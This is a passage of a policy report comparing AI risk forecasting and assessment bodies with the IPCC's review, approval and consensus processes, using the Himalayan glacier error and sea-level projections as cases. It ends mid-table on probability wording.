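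LEAP ran into a similar problem. It asked members what share of the panel would, in 2030, describe progress over the preceding years as slow, moderate or rapid, and the average answer for "rapid" was 23%. This could mean a 23% chance of rapid progress, or near-certainty that 23% of the panel will call it rapid. The organisers revised their report after readers objected, according to the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

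### From short-range accuracy to long-range risk

Accuracy on the tournament's early questions did not show whose estimates for 2100 to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between short-range accuracy and every long-range risk estimate it checked, and none was statistically significant.

This result does not prove that skill is useless over long ranges, because the participants were so similar in accuracy that there was little variation to correlate, and only 38 questions had resolved, few of them about AI. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and will test forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

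Short-range results are evidence about one input to the risk estimates, the speed of AI progress. In a follow-up question, superforecasters raised their median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed that AGI arrives by 2070. That is still well below the experts' 3%, so disagreement about speed explains only part of the gap. The rest is disagreement about what advanced AI would do and how well people would respond, which benchmark scores can't settle.

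*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP's mid-2026 estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, defined as killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. An official who considers rapid progress 25% likely, and treats everything else as slow, would estimate the overall risk at 4%. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 50% because experts have underestimated AI before would increase that estimate to 6%. Past forecasting errors support that adjustment, but they give no reason to change the 2% or the 10%, which nobody has been able to check.

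Median forecasts from broad panels of experts or superforecasters have repeatedly been too slow about AI capabilities, and policymakers can use this pattern to adjust such panels' near-term capability forecasts. A cybersecurity agency planning for 2028 should prepare for the capabilities expected by the quarter of the panel that forecasts the fastest progress. It should not apply the same correction to forecasts of public reaction, or to forecasts from people who already expect very fast progress and were roughly right about benchmarks in 2025.

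The range of estimates matters most in forecasts of catastrophe. Rewording the question can move the median estimate for extinction from 5% to 10%, and selecting different experts can move it further. An official deciding whether a costly safeguard is worthwhile should test the decision at both 0.38% and 3%. If the safeguard is worthwhile at the lower figure, the official doesn't need to resolve the dispute between the two groups first.

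## How do IPCC-style assessments go wrong?

Officials usually learn about forecasts and risk models from assessments rather than from the original work, and the body that writes an assessment can lose or distort good evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations agencies founded in 1988 and which now has 195 member governments, has a long public record of such failures and of attempts to fix them. People designing scientific panels on biodiversity, chemicals and AI have used it as a model.

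### How the IPCC writes a report

Three working groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and mitigation (ways to reduce emissions). Each writes its own report, under procedures that the IPCC (2013) sets out in this order:

1. Governments, observer organisations and the IPCC's elected leaders, the Bureau, nominate people for a scoping meeting, which drafts an outline. The governments then agree on the outline, schedule and budget.
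2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The working group's leaders choose from these lists, and can add experts they know from published work.
3. The lead authors write a first draft, and experts normally have eight weeks to comment.
4. The authors write a second draft, which experts and governments review together with a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short text most officials will read. They have at least eight weeks.
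5. The authors prepare a final draft, and governments send written comments on the summary.
6. Government delegates go through the summary line by line with the authors, usually for a week. A sentence passes when nobody objects any longer.

Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors deal properly with the comments. Governments "accept" the chapters as a balanced whole, without going through them line by line, and the lead authors remain responsible for the content. After acceptance, the only substantive changes the rules allow are those that make the chapters consistent with the summary.

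### The glacier error

In the IPCC's fourth assessment (2007), the working group on impacts wrote that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, and perhaps sooner, if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The source was a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF. The mistake became public in early 2010, and the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), traced the claim through the assessment's drafts.

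Six experts reviewed that section of the first draft, and none criticised it. One reviewer of the second draft pointed out that the glaciers could not disappear by 2035 if, as the next sentence said, they would still cover 100,000 square kilometres that year. The writing team noted, "Missed to clarify this one". Another reviewer wrote that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya seemed to be growing, and suggested studies to consult. The team replied that it could not get the studies but would consider them for the final version. The Indian government, commenting on the summary, asked the writers to cite a source for the claim or delete it. The writers shortened the summary's regional text but left the claim in the chapter.

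Reviewers found the problem in time, but the authors did not act on it. Workload was probably one reason. The Asia chapter received 1,553 comments over two drafts, the whole assessment received about 90,000, and authors had to document a response to each. The review editors could have insisted on a proper answer but did not. IPCC rules already required authors to critically assess sources that had not been peer reviewed, but nobody enforced that requirement here.

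The committee's main remedy was to sort the comments by seriousness. Review editors would summarise the most serious issues soon after the comments arrived. Authors would answer those in detail, reply briefly to other substantive comments and not reply to editorial ones. In November 2011 the IPCC made decisions on the quality of review, anonymous expert review and approval sessions, and revised its procedures (IPCC 2011). The 2013 version of the procedures includes a protocol for investigating possible errors and commits the IPCC to publishing the drafts, comments and authors' replies once a report is final.

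The committee warned that review would not be truly independent as long as the people in charge of writing a report also chose its review editors. Under the 2013 rules, the working group's leaders still choose the editors, one of whom is normally a member of that leadership.

The committee also found that the impacts report attached "high confidence" to statements so vague that they were difficult to refute. This problem is harder to fix with better review, because reviewers can't easily object to a statement that isn't wrong. The committee recommended giving probabilities only for well-defined outcomes with enough evidence, and stating what each probability is based on.

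### What governments cut in 2014

In April 2014, governments met to approve the summary of the IPCC's mitigation report. The draft linked rising emissions to population growth and expanding economies in the developing world, mainly in China, and governments deleted the diagrams that illustrated this. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes conflicts over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Both mattered for the negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement, and several governments did not want them in the summary. Some authors complained afterwards that the summary had become the work of the policymakers it was meant to inform.

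In the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014), Chris Field, then co-chair of the impacts group, said that scientists can move findings into or out of the summary, while governments have a "one-way valve" and can only take them out. This keeps out sentences the scientists consider false, but it doesn't stop governments from removing true ones.

Authors who object to a deletion have few options. They can threaten to resign, but that will not work often. De Pryck retells an account by the philosopher John Broome, a lead author, in which governments almost deleted a paragraph on climate justice from the 2014 synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

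Governments fight over the wording because they expect to be held to it. Delegates generally assume that nobody can question an approved statement later in treaty talks, so an approved graph can weaken a country's negotiating position. Governments also influence the text well before the final meeting. Some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" in the outline, and authors drafting the summary look for sentences that a government would refuse to accept, which can lead them to censor themselves.

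The InterAcademy Council recommended that governments send written comments before the approval meeting. The 2013 rules include that step, but it did not prevent the deletions in April 2014. The council also suggested adopting the summary section by section, which would give delegates fewer chances to bargain over single sentences, but the 2013 rules kept line-by-line approval. Some researchers would instead give more prominence to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments are less likely to have toned down. Others want to move the most political questions to a separate process outside the IPCC.

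Filtering can also make a summary more negative than the full report. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency found that the IPCC's 2007 summary on impacts focused more on the harms of climate change than the chapters did, an approach governments had agreed to.

### The timetable dispute

An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years. In the current cycle, the seventh, governments chose new leadership in 2023 and authors were selected in August 2025, but nobody knows when the three main reports will appear. Governments disagree about whether to publish them in time for the second global stocktake, a review of collective progress under the Paris Agreement that ends at a climate summit in late 2028. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), the October 2026 meeting in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the strongest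 supporters of publishing the impacts and mitigation reports after the stocktake. An envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four options that remained at the end of the meeting.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
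| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Only options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before the summit. But the stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and governments examine the evidence, ends in June 2028, and under every option only the physical science report would be ready by then. Bomzan, who writes for the advocacy group Third World Network, stresses the case against hurrying, which is that authors would have less than three years, an unprecedented pace for the IPCC. Both sides have a point, but rushing a report would give authors even less time to deal with comments like those on the glaciers.

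Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that in early December 2026 governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but postponed the decision on the report timetable to a meeting in Singapore in March. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 required a decision before the end of 2026. If he was right, the postponement has ruled out publishing by then. According to Basu's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026), the budget deal keeps the cycle on track. But Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, called the IPCC's press release "misleading" because work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

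The immediate cause of the delay is that governments set the IPCC's schedule by consensus, so a few of them can hold it up. The InterAcademy Council proposed an executive committee to make decisions between full meetings, and the IPCC now has one, but all the governments still decide the timetable. The Council also suggested publishing the physical science report a year or two before the others. In the four timetable options, the gap between the first report and the last is only four to 14 months.

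### More literature than authors can read

Climate research has grown faster than the IPCC's coverage of it. *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025) cites an estimate that the studies cited in the first assessment, in 1990, were equal to about 60% of the climate research indexed in the database Web of Science, compared with about 15% for the sixth assessment. This share fell even though the reports became longer. Two of the three main reports in the sixth cycle exceed 2,000 pages and the other exceeds 3,000.

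Citing a lower share of the literature is not necessarily a failure. Al Khourdajie accepts that authors may partly be choosing better studies, and hundreds of similar papers may add little to the best few. But as with the AI assessments, readers can't tell which studies the authors rejected and which they missed, because the chapters list only the studies they cite. The InterAcademy Council suggested that chapters could list every paper the authors considered and explain how they reached their conclusions. That would solve the problem but make the reports even longer.

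Al Khourdajie discusses another proposal, that authors assess existing syntheses instead of individual studies. That would make the reading manageable, but the assessment would inherit the errors and delays of the reviews it relies on. The delays would matter more in AI than in climate science, because the median AI study is already more than a year behind its subject.

### Who gets to write

The InterAcademy Council found that the IPCC had no formal criteria for choosing authors. Few of the people who wrote to its committee knew why IPCC leaders had picked some candidates and not others. Many scientists from developing countries were frustrated that the official who handles their government's nominations did not always put forward the best candidates, either because the official did not know them or for political reasons.

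In the fourth assessment, five of the seven regional chapters in the impacts report had at most one contributing author from outside the region, although some leading experts on a region live elsewhere. Authors also tend to give too much weight to their own views, and some people told the committee that chapters did not always cite views the lead authors disagreed with.

The IPCC has since adopted criteria for choosing authors. The 2013 rules require each working group's leaders to aim for a range of views, a balance of regions and genders, and a mix of new and experienced authors. A team should normally have at least two authors from developing countries. The leaders must report how far they met these aims.

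Scientists also face barriers outside the rules. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025), a study meant to help design a panel on drug-resistant infections, lists limited resources, unequal access to the literature and the difficulty of staying involved for years. A scientist whose university cannot pay for journals is at a disadvantage even after being selected.

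### Slow learning from the sixth cycle

In September 2022 the IPCC's member governments asked its leadership to collect lessons from the sixth assessment cycle. *Ad Hoc Group on Lessons Learned from the Sixth Assessment Cycle* (2024) describes what followed. An informal group wrote a first report, which the governments received before their July 2023 meeting but did not discuss there. In January 2024 they set up a second group, with 69 members from 38 countries. It met online five times, and its members made little use of an internet platform for exchanging ideas between meetings.

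In July 2024, 22 months after the original request, the group delivered an unranked list of more than 50 topics. The leaders of the seventh cycle had already taken office. The co-chairs stated that the list implied no consensus or endorsement. It includes the growth of the literature, access to paywalled journals, self-citation, more transparent author selection, and whether to extend the conflict-of-interest policy to contributing authors. Several of these topics were already in the 2010 review. The group also left open whether the IPCC should collect lessons during a cycle or only at the end.

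The response to the glacier error was much more productive. The UN and the IPCC asked for an outside review in March 2010, the committee finished within six months, and the IPCC had revised its procedures by November 2011, 20 months after the request. The committee could make recommendations without the agreement of dozens of governments, but it also worked during a public scandal, which gave the IPCC a strong reason to listen. Two cases are too few to show which mattered more.

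### The case for the IPCC's way of working

The IPCC's defenders argue that approval makes governments co-owners of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then its chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". De Pryck agrees that approval is one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate, and most government comments make the text clearer. Field called many of their interventions "incredibly helpful". Hughes and colleagues conclude that those who have to act on an assessment should help produce it. Their evidence comes mainly from people who have worked in the IPCC or studied it, not from a comparison with assessments that governments never approved.

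Approving a report gives governments only limited ownership of its findings. After governments approved a special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, the United States stated for the record that approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next climate summit, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Approval did not commit these governments to act on the findings, though campaigners have since used approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

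The second defence is that scientists can refuse changes. The InterAcademy Council confirmed that the co-chairs and lead authors reject revisions that contradict the underlying report, and noted that governments with opposing interests may cancel out each other's influence. But the final meetings commonly end in an all-night session, which favours large delegations, and authors sometimes sit next to officials from their own government. John Houghton, one of the IPCC's leaders, claimed in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political reasons, but the 2014 deletions make that very hard to maintain as a general rule.

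Defenders also point to the small number of errors. *Evaluation of the procedures to conduct IPCC assessment reports*, a page from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT), mentions "a very small number" in a report that drew on thousands of studies, and the Netherlands agency found that the errors did not affect the key conclusions. This defends the IPCC's main conclusions well, but it is weaker evidence about the error rate, because people notice a mistake in a dramatic claim about vanishing glaciers much sooner than one in a dull claim.

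### Which failures threaten AI assessments?

The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN scientific panel's reports on AI differ from IPCC assessments in ways that remove some of these risks and create others.

| Failure | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that survive review | Exposed: writers choose which comments to adopt | More exposed: no outside review described for its first report |
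| Cuts by governments | Avoided: governments comment but have no veto | Avoided: no government approval |
| Slowness | Mostly avoided: about one edition a year | Mostly avoided: annual reports and briefs |
| Too much literature | Exposed: no search protocol described | Exposed: no search protocol described |
| Narrow authorship | Exposed: the chair chooses the writers | Partly exposed: global membership, some industry ties |
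| Weak learning | Partly exposed | Too early to tell |
| Dependence on company data (new) | Exposed | Exposed |
| Thin review of fast texts (new) | Less exposed: two rounds of review | Exposed through its briefs |

An error like the one about the glaciers could easily occur in an AI assessment. Peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of the references in the physical science report of the IPCC's third assessment, but 59% in the impacts report and 36% in the mitigation report. AI assessments must also rely heavily on sources other than journal articles, because the newest results appear in preprints and company documents. Investigators could trace the glacier claim only because the IPCC had kept every comment and reply. If an AI body published its own record, outsiders could trace its claims too, and sorting the comments as the InterAcademy Council recommended would take very little effort.

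The AI bodies prevent governments from cutting findings, but this leaves governments with less ownership of the reports. No government has approved the text of either report, so any of them can ignore a finding without contradicting itself. According to Oweke, when governments designed the UN panel, developing countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide its administration, while richer countries strongly opposed any route for government influence. A possible compromise is to ask governments for a written public response within, say, three months of publication. They would have to take a position on the findings but could not remove any.

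Findings can be blocked even when governments don't take part in the drafting. The UN panel needs broad consensus among its members, so a determined minority of them could keep a finding out, much as governments did in 2014.

An annual report largely solves the problem of slowness, but makes the literature harder to handle. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. If the UN panel's 40 members divided these up, each would have about 464 to read on top of a normal job. Only some of the papers concern risk, but someone would have to screen them all to find out which. Panel members will rely on the studies they already know, so it matters more who is on the panel.

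The UN panel limits the number of members per country, which on paper makes its membership broader than that of many expert bodies, but it is still vulnerable to members' shared interests and networks. As Oweke notes, critics have accused some of the American technology companies that employ panel members of suppressing unfavourable research by their staff. The IPCC's experience suggests publishing the selection criteria, reporting how far the panel meets them, and applying conflict-of-interest rules to everyone who contributes text.

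Frequent publication should help the AI bodies learn. The UN panel could publish six or seven annual reports in the time the IPCC takes for one cycle, and improve its method after each. But the method will improve only if somebody checks the earlier reports, and the sixth-cycle exercise suggests that a large group of insiders is a poor choice for this. A small outside committee with a fixed deadline, like the one in 2010, would be better, and it should be appointed without waiting for a scandal.

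Climate science has no close equivalent to AI assessors' dependence on company data. Much of the IPCC's physical science report concerns quantities that researchers can measure independently, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide, and reviewers can ask to see unpublished material that an author cites. In AI, a reviewer who doubts a developer's test result often can't see the test, the failed runs or the model. If AI assessors strictly required the same access, they would lose much of the best evidence on new systems. They could instead mark each finding that rests on data no outsider has examined, so that officials know which claims haven't been independently checked.

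Fast, lightly reviewed briefs are the other new risk. The IPCC's standard review periods for a full report total about 16 weeks, roughly twice as long as the UN panel took to publish its brief on the OpenAI incident.

The IPCC also has a shorter format, the technical paper. Its most important rule is that it may use only material from reports that have already passed full review. Experts and governments get at least four weeks to comment on a draft, and governments then get at least four more to comment on the revised version. Authors can put dissenting views in a footnote, and the cover must state that the IPCC has not formally accepted the text.

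A brief about a new AI incident cannot meet that last condition, because the evidence is new. It therefore needs more checking than an IPCC technical paper, but currently gets less time for it. Having a few outside specialists review the OpenAI brief for two weeks, and publishing their comments alongside it, would have delayed it only slightly and let officials see which of its claims other experts disputed.

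## Does seeking consensus understate risk?

Scientists may soften a warning in an IPCC summary before government delegates read the draft and have a chance to cut it. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue in *Climate change prediction* that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. They call this "erring on the side of least drama" and suspect it is stronger in groups writing an assessment than in individuals. If they are right, officials should treat a consensus report as closer to a lower bound on the danger than to a best estimate.

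### Why scientists might lean towards caution

The proposed cause is that scientists are punished more for false alarms than for missed warnings. In January 1992, NASA scientists found high levels of an ozone-destroying chemical over the Arctic. In February they warned that a large ozone hole could open that spring, but the late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. Newspapers accused NASA of crying wolf, and a spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". A severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011. Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for understating a threat.

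Suppose a false alarm damages a scientist's reputation four times as much as a missed warning. A scientist who wants to minimise the expected damage will warn only if the danger is more than 80% likely (4/(4 + 1)). A city that would lose 19 times as much from an unexpected flood as from unnecessary preparations needs a warning once a flood is more than 5% likely (1/(1 + 19)).

Political attacks are probably not the whole explanation. Many palaeontologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had wiped out the dinosaurs, although no industry had a stake in the answer. One of them said a colleague would probably prefer the hypothesis that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment".

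Requiring consensus can add to the effect or work against it, depending on what the panel is trying to say. Suppose five experts put the highest plausible sea-level rise this century at 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. All five accept the sentence "the rise could reach 0.6 metres", but only one accepts "the rise could reach 2 metres", so a panel that needs unanimity prints the lowest figure. The same rule also prevents the panel from stating a ceiling below 2 metres, because at least one expert would reject it. Consensus therefore understates risk when a panel prints warnings without ceilings, or when readers take its silence as a sign of safety.

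### What the 2007 report left out

The best-known case is the West Antarctic ice sheet, which holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres. In 2001 the IPCC judged that it would be stable until 2100 and gave a very uncertain figure for the longer term. New observations then showed parts of it changing much faster than the models simulated.

The summary of the IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100 and noted that this excluded any rapid change in ice flow. The report calculated the contributions from warming water, mountain glaciers and melting at the surface of the ice sheets, and assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the recent rate. It could instead have used the ice-flow models with a warning, presented a variety of rougher estimates, or labelled its figures a probable lower bound. Some of the rougher estimates had not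 yet passed peer review, and several authors later defended the decision as the best one possible at the time.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, objected that numbers in a consensus report become fixed in policymakers' minds. According to the extracts in Grist's *climate change the limits of consensus*, they pointed out that the IPCC's 2007 range for sea-level rise was narrower than its 2001 range and had a lower top, although scientists had become less sure about the ice sheets. They argued that the IPCC could have used expert elicitation to explore the long-term risk.

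In the letter *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), Solomon and colleagues called the criticism misleading and pointed to the written caveats. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied in *Response* (2008) that people often quoted the 59 centimetres without those caveats. The critics have the stronger argument, because even a correct caveat does little to help an official who sees only the table, and the IPCC could have put "lower bound" in the table itself.

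The evidence that a wish for consensus caused the omission is weaker. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) reports interviews with people involved, none of whom mentioned pressure to agree. It concludes that the new data were the main cause and that the way the IPCC organised its chapters and writing teams made the uncertainty look greater. Elsewhere in the same assessment, IPCC authors published wide ranges despite disagreement, for example on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles.

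Projections in the wider field were also lower at the time. According to *Evolution of 21st Century Sea Level Rise Projections* (2018), the upper projections in studies that gave several estimates ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s, 0.6 to 0.9 metres in 2007 and 0.5 to 2.5 metres since 2013. The IPCC's figure of 0.59 metres was therefore only just below the 2007 range.

*On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) is a useful check because Curry, a climate scientist, often criticises the IPCC for overconfidence. Curry found no misconduct but thought that leaving out the ice sheet did not help policymakers, and that the 2007 authors should have explained what had changed since 2001.

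### What later reports gave

The IPCC raised its upper figures for sea-level rise as its authors included more of the ice in their projections. *Sea-level projections, adaptation planning, and actionable science* (Lipscomb, Behar and Morrison, 2025) gives the later figures, which assume high greenhouse gas emissions.

| IPCC report | Upper figure for 2100 | Treatment of ice |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.59 m | Excludes rapid changes in ice flow |
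| 2013 | 0.98 m | Excludes a possible collapse of parts of Antarctica |
| 2021, medium confidence | 1.6 m | Includes only processes that scientists understand fairly well |
| 2021, low confidence | 2.4 m | Adds poorly understood processes, such as collapsing ice cliffs |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2021 figures are 95th percentiles and the earlier reports defined their ranges differently.

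When Bamber and Aspinall questioned ice-sheet experts for a 2013 study, their answers differed so much that the IPCC took them as evidence that experts had no consensus on the probability of a collapse. For its 2021 report, the IPCC used a 2019 elicitation study that Cooke co-wrote, but only in its low-confidence projections, because nobody knew how many of the experts had included the poorly understood processes in their estimates. A panel on AI risk could avoid this problem by asking each expert which routes to disaster their probability covers.

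One study then led planners to overestimate sea-level rise. In 2016 DeConto and Pollard published a model in which Antarctica alone could raise the sea by more than a metre by 2100, mainly because tall ice cliffs would collapse. A US government report in 2017 cited it in support of an "extreme" scenario of 2.5 metres. California raised its high-end planning figure for 2100 from 1.4 metres in 2013 to 3.1 in 2018, then cut it to 2.0 in 2024. By then, other researchers had challenged the model's assumptions, and DeConto and colleagues had lowered their own projection of Antarctica's contribution this century to half a metre or less.

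Lipscomb and colleagues think scientists can now rule out a sea-level rise above about 1.5 metres with medium confidence, which would mean the highest estimates were twice what current knowledge supports. But *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), the advocacy group ICCI's summary of a new journal paper, reports that ice-sheet models still miss some processes and may underestimate the rise.

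### Central estimates and extremes

Climate scientists' central estimates have not been consistently too low. An analysis by Roger Pielke Jr., summarised by Brysse and colleagues, found that the IPCC's first report projected too much warming and that its next three were broadly in line with observations.

Sea-level projections have a more mixed record. In its 2001 report, the IPCC projected a rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but the sea rose 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Its 1996 report was more accurate. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* reports that the IPCC projected almost 8 centimetres over 30 years and about 9 occurred. But the IPCC underestimated the ice sheets' share by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated other contributions by about 1, which hid part of the error in the component that could one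 day add metres.

Newer projections do not show the same bias. In *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, Camargo found that projections and observations agreed within the 90% confidence interval across 96% of the ocean's area. The projections tended to overestimate the rise from added water, such as melted ice.

Nobody can check the extremes until 2100, but a rough extrapolation suggests that the 2007 ceiling was too low. If the sea rose 9 centimetres in 30 years while its rate of rise doubled, the rate went from about 2 to 4 millimetres a year. Adding another 2 millimetres a year every 30 years would bring the total rise to nearly 60 centimetres by 2100, the top of the 2007 range, without any sudden change in the ice.

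The evidence therefore supports the claim that assessors tend to leave out processes they cannot model, but not the broader claim that they are generally timid. The worst outcomes often depend on the omitted processes. In another example, most researchers studying stratospheric ozone had discounted certain chemical reactions, and nearly all models omitted them, until the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 showed how much they mattered.

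Even the narrower claim has weak points. Oppenheimer co-wrote all three main papers behind it, so they are not independent. Brysse and colleagues drew on a small number of projections, mostly from the IPCC's physical science group, and left the study of rare, extreme outcomes to later research. They also mention another possible cause, that predictions may lag behind any system whose changes accelerate.

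People who accuse climate scientists of alarmism have examples too. The 2007 assessment that gave the 59 centimetres also contained the error about the Himalayan glaciers. Lipscomb and colleagues have seen pressure to adopt very high sea-level figures, perhaps to motivate emission cuts, and pressure to lower them to save money.

### Does the argument apply to AI?

Estimates of AI risk vary more than projections of sea-level rise do. Upper projections of sea-level rise differ by up to a factor of about five, while in the 2022 forecasting tournament the median AI expert's estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the median superforecaster's. If a panel of AI experts and superforecasters had to agree on one number, some members could think it understated the danger and others that it exaggerated it.

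The incentives are also less one-sided than in NASA's case. Researchers who warn of an AI catastrophe risk ridicule if nothing happens, but they may also gain attention and support from donors who worry about extinction. Those who play down the danger may stay on good terms with the companies that employ many people in the field. Critics suspect the UN panel of both biases. Tucker and colleagues object to its emphasis on catastrophe, and Oweke worries about industry influence. Neither complaint shows whether the panel overstates or understates risk, partly because the panel seldom gives estimates.

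Broad expert panels' median forecasts of AI capabilities have repeatedly been too low, which fits the argument that scientists err on the side of least drama. But the panelists forecast individually, so seeking consensus cannot have caused the error. There are no outcomes to compare with estimates of catastrophic harm.

The part of the climate case that applies best to AI is the omission of processes that nobody can model. SaferAI's estimates of losses from cyberattacks, for example, leave out rare disasters that cost a thousand times more than usual. If an assessment body printed such estimates as a range in a table and explained the exclusion elsewhere, it would repeat the mistake of 2007.

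Consensus also has advantages, and they may be greater for AI than for climate. In a United Nations University brief, *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) argue that AI policy is unstable because scientists do not yet agree on what AI is or what it will do. Oppenheimer and colleagues themselves credited early IPCC consensus with helping bring about the climate treaties, and wanted more emphasis on extremes only once the basic science was established. By that reasoning, an AI panel should seek agreement on what researchers have observed and how good the evidence is, but publish the range of views on how likely a catastrophe is.

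### Remedies

Supporters of each remedy rely on precedents and single cases rather than experiments.

| Remedy | Best evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the full spread of estimates | IPCC authors did this for climate sensitivity in 2007 | Planners may adopt the highest figure |
| Record dissent in footnotes | The rules for IPCC technical papers and the first AI Safety Report allow it | Readers often ignore qualifications |
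| Minority reports | A proposal from a University of East Anglia workshop about the IPCC | A small group can look as large as the majority |
| A separate section on extreme risks | The IPCC's two sets of projections in 2021 | The extreme figures come without probabilities |
| Independent parallel assessments | Several teams gave higher sea-level figures soon after 2007 | Teams often share data and members |
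| Supermajority voting | Rules of other UN bodies | The majority can remove a warning |

The separate section has the most informative record. New Zealand based its high-end sea-level planning figure on the IPCC's medium-confidence projections and kept the low-confidence ones for stress tests of long-lived projects. Its figure stayed close to one metre, while California's more than doubled and then fell. This comparison is not a neutral test, because Lipscomb and colleagues chose the cases to support their recommendation and Behar works for San Francisco's water utility.

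One proposal is that governments should build or buy things only on the basis of findings that several independent lines of evidence support. A city might build a levee for a 1-metre rise in sea level and leave room to raise it for 1.5 metres. If a new, uncertain study predicted 3 metres, the city could allow for further reinforcement if doing so cost little, but it should not pay now for a much wider base. An AI regulator could likewise use uncertain scenarios to justify cheap or reversible steps, such as rehearsing an emergency shutdown. The rule suits levees because the sea rises slowly enough for a city to add to them later, so it is less suitable for a danger that could arrive suddenly.

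Panels can easily record dissent. Tebboth and Warren (2023), in *UEA Workshop on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, report that participants thought panels settle on the lowest common denominator for rare, high-impact events. They suggested minority reports, or marking contested statements with the number of countries that disagree. But the dispute over the 59 centimetres suggests that a footnote will not correct a prominent number, so dissenters' estimates should be in the same table as the majority's.

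Oppenheimer and colleagues suggested that small, perhaps competing, teams should write short reports on specific risks. Something similar happened after 2007, when four broad assessments listed by RealClimate (2010), a blog by climate scientists, all concluded that the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100. The four were not fully independent, because one of them, the Copenhagen Diagnosis, drew on much of the same data as earlier critics of the IPCC. The two international AI assessments are not fully independent either, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. A third team that shares no members with them would therefore add more than another joint exercise.

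Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed supermajority voting in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published before the UN settled the panel's design. Independent experts would write an annual report, and a council of 40 governments would approve it. Any government could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds vote, or 27 governments. In the IPCC, by contrast, a single government can hold up a sentence. The proposal cites similar voting rules at the General Assembly and the International Atomic Energy Agency. These precedents show that governments accept such rules, but not that the rules make reports more accurate.

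The proposal deals mainly with obstruction by governments. The experts would still agree on their draft by consensus, though Morse and colleagues also wanted them to include all credible positions. The UN did not adopt the council. The UN's panel could apply the two-thirds rule to its own members, but the gain might be small. Among the five sea-level experts, the rule would raise the figure from 0.6 to 0.8 metres, because four of them accept 0.8 and only three accept 1. A table of all five estimates would show the official that one expert considers 2 metres possible.

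## Do policymakers understand and act on what a synthesis says?

A table of five experts' estimates helps an official only if the official understands the numbers as the panel meant them and then uses them. Much of the research on how people understand such estimates has tested members of the public, and the best studies of whether officials use them come from outside AI.

### Words for probability

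In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led their office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds they meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, and their odds ranged from 20 to 80 to 80 to 20.

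Calibrated uncertainty language is meant to prevent this by giving each term a stated probability range. The two best-known scales are those of the IPCC and the US intelligence agencies.

| Phrase (IPCC / US intelligence) | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
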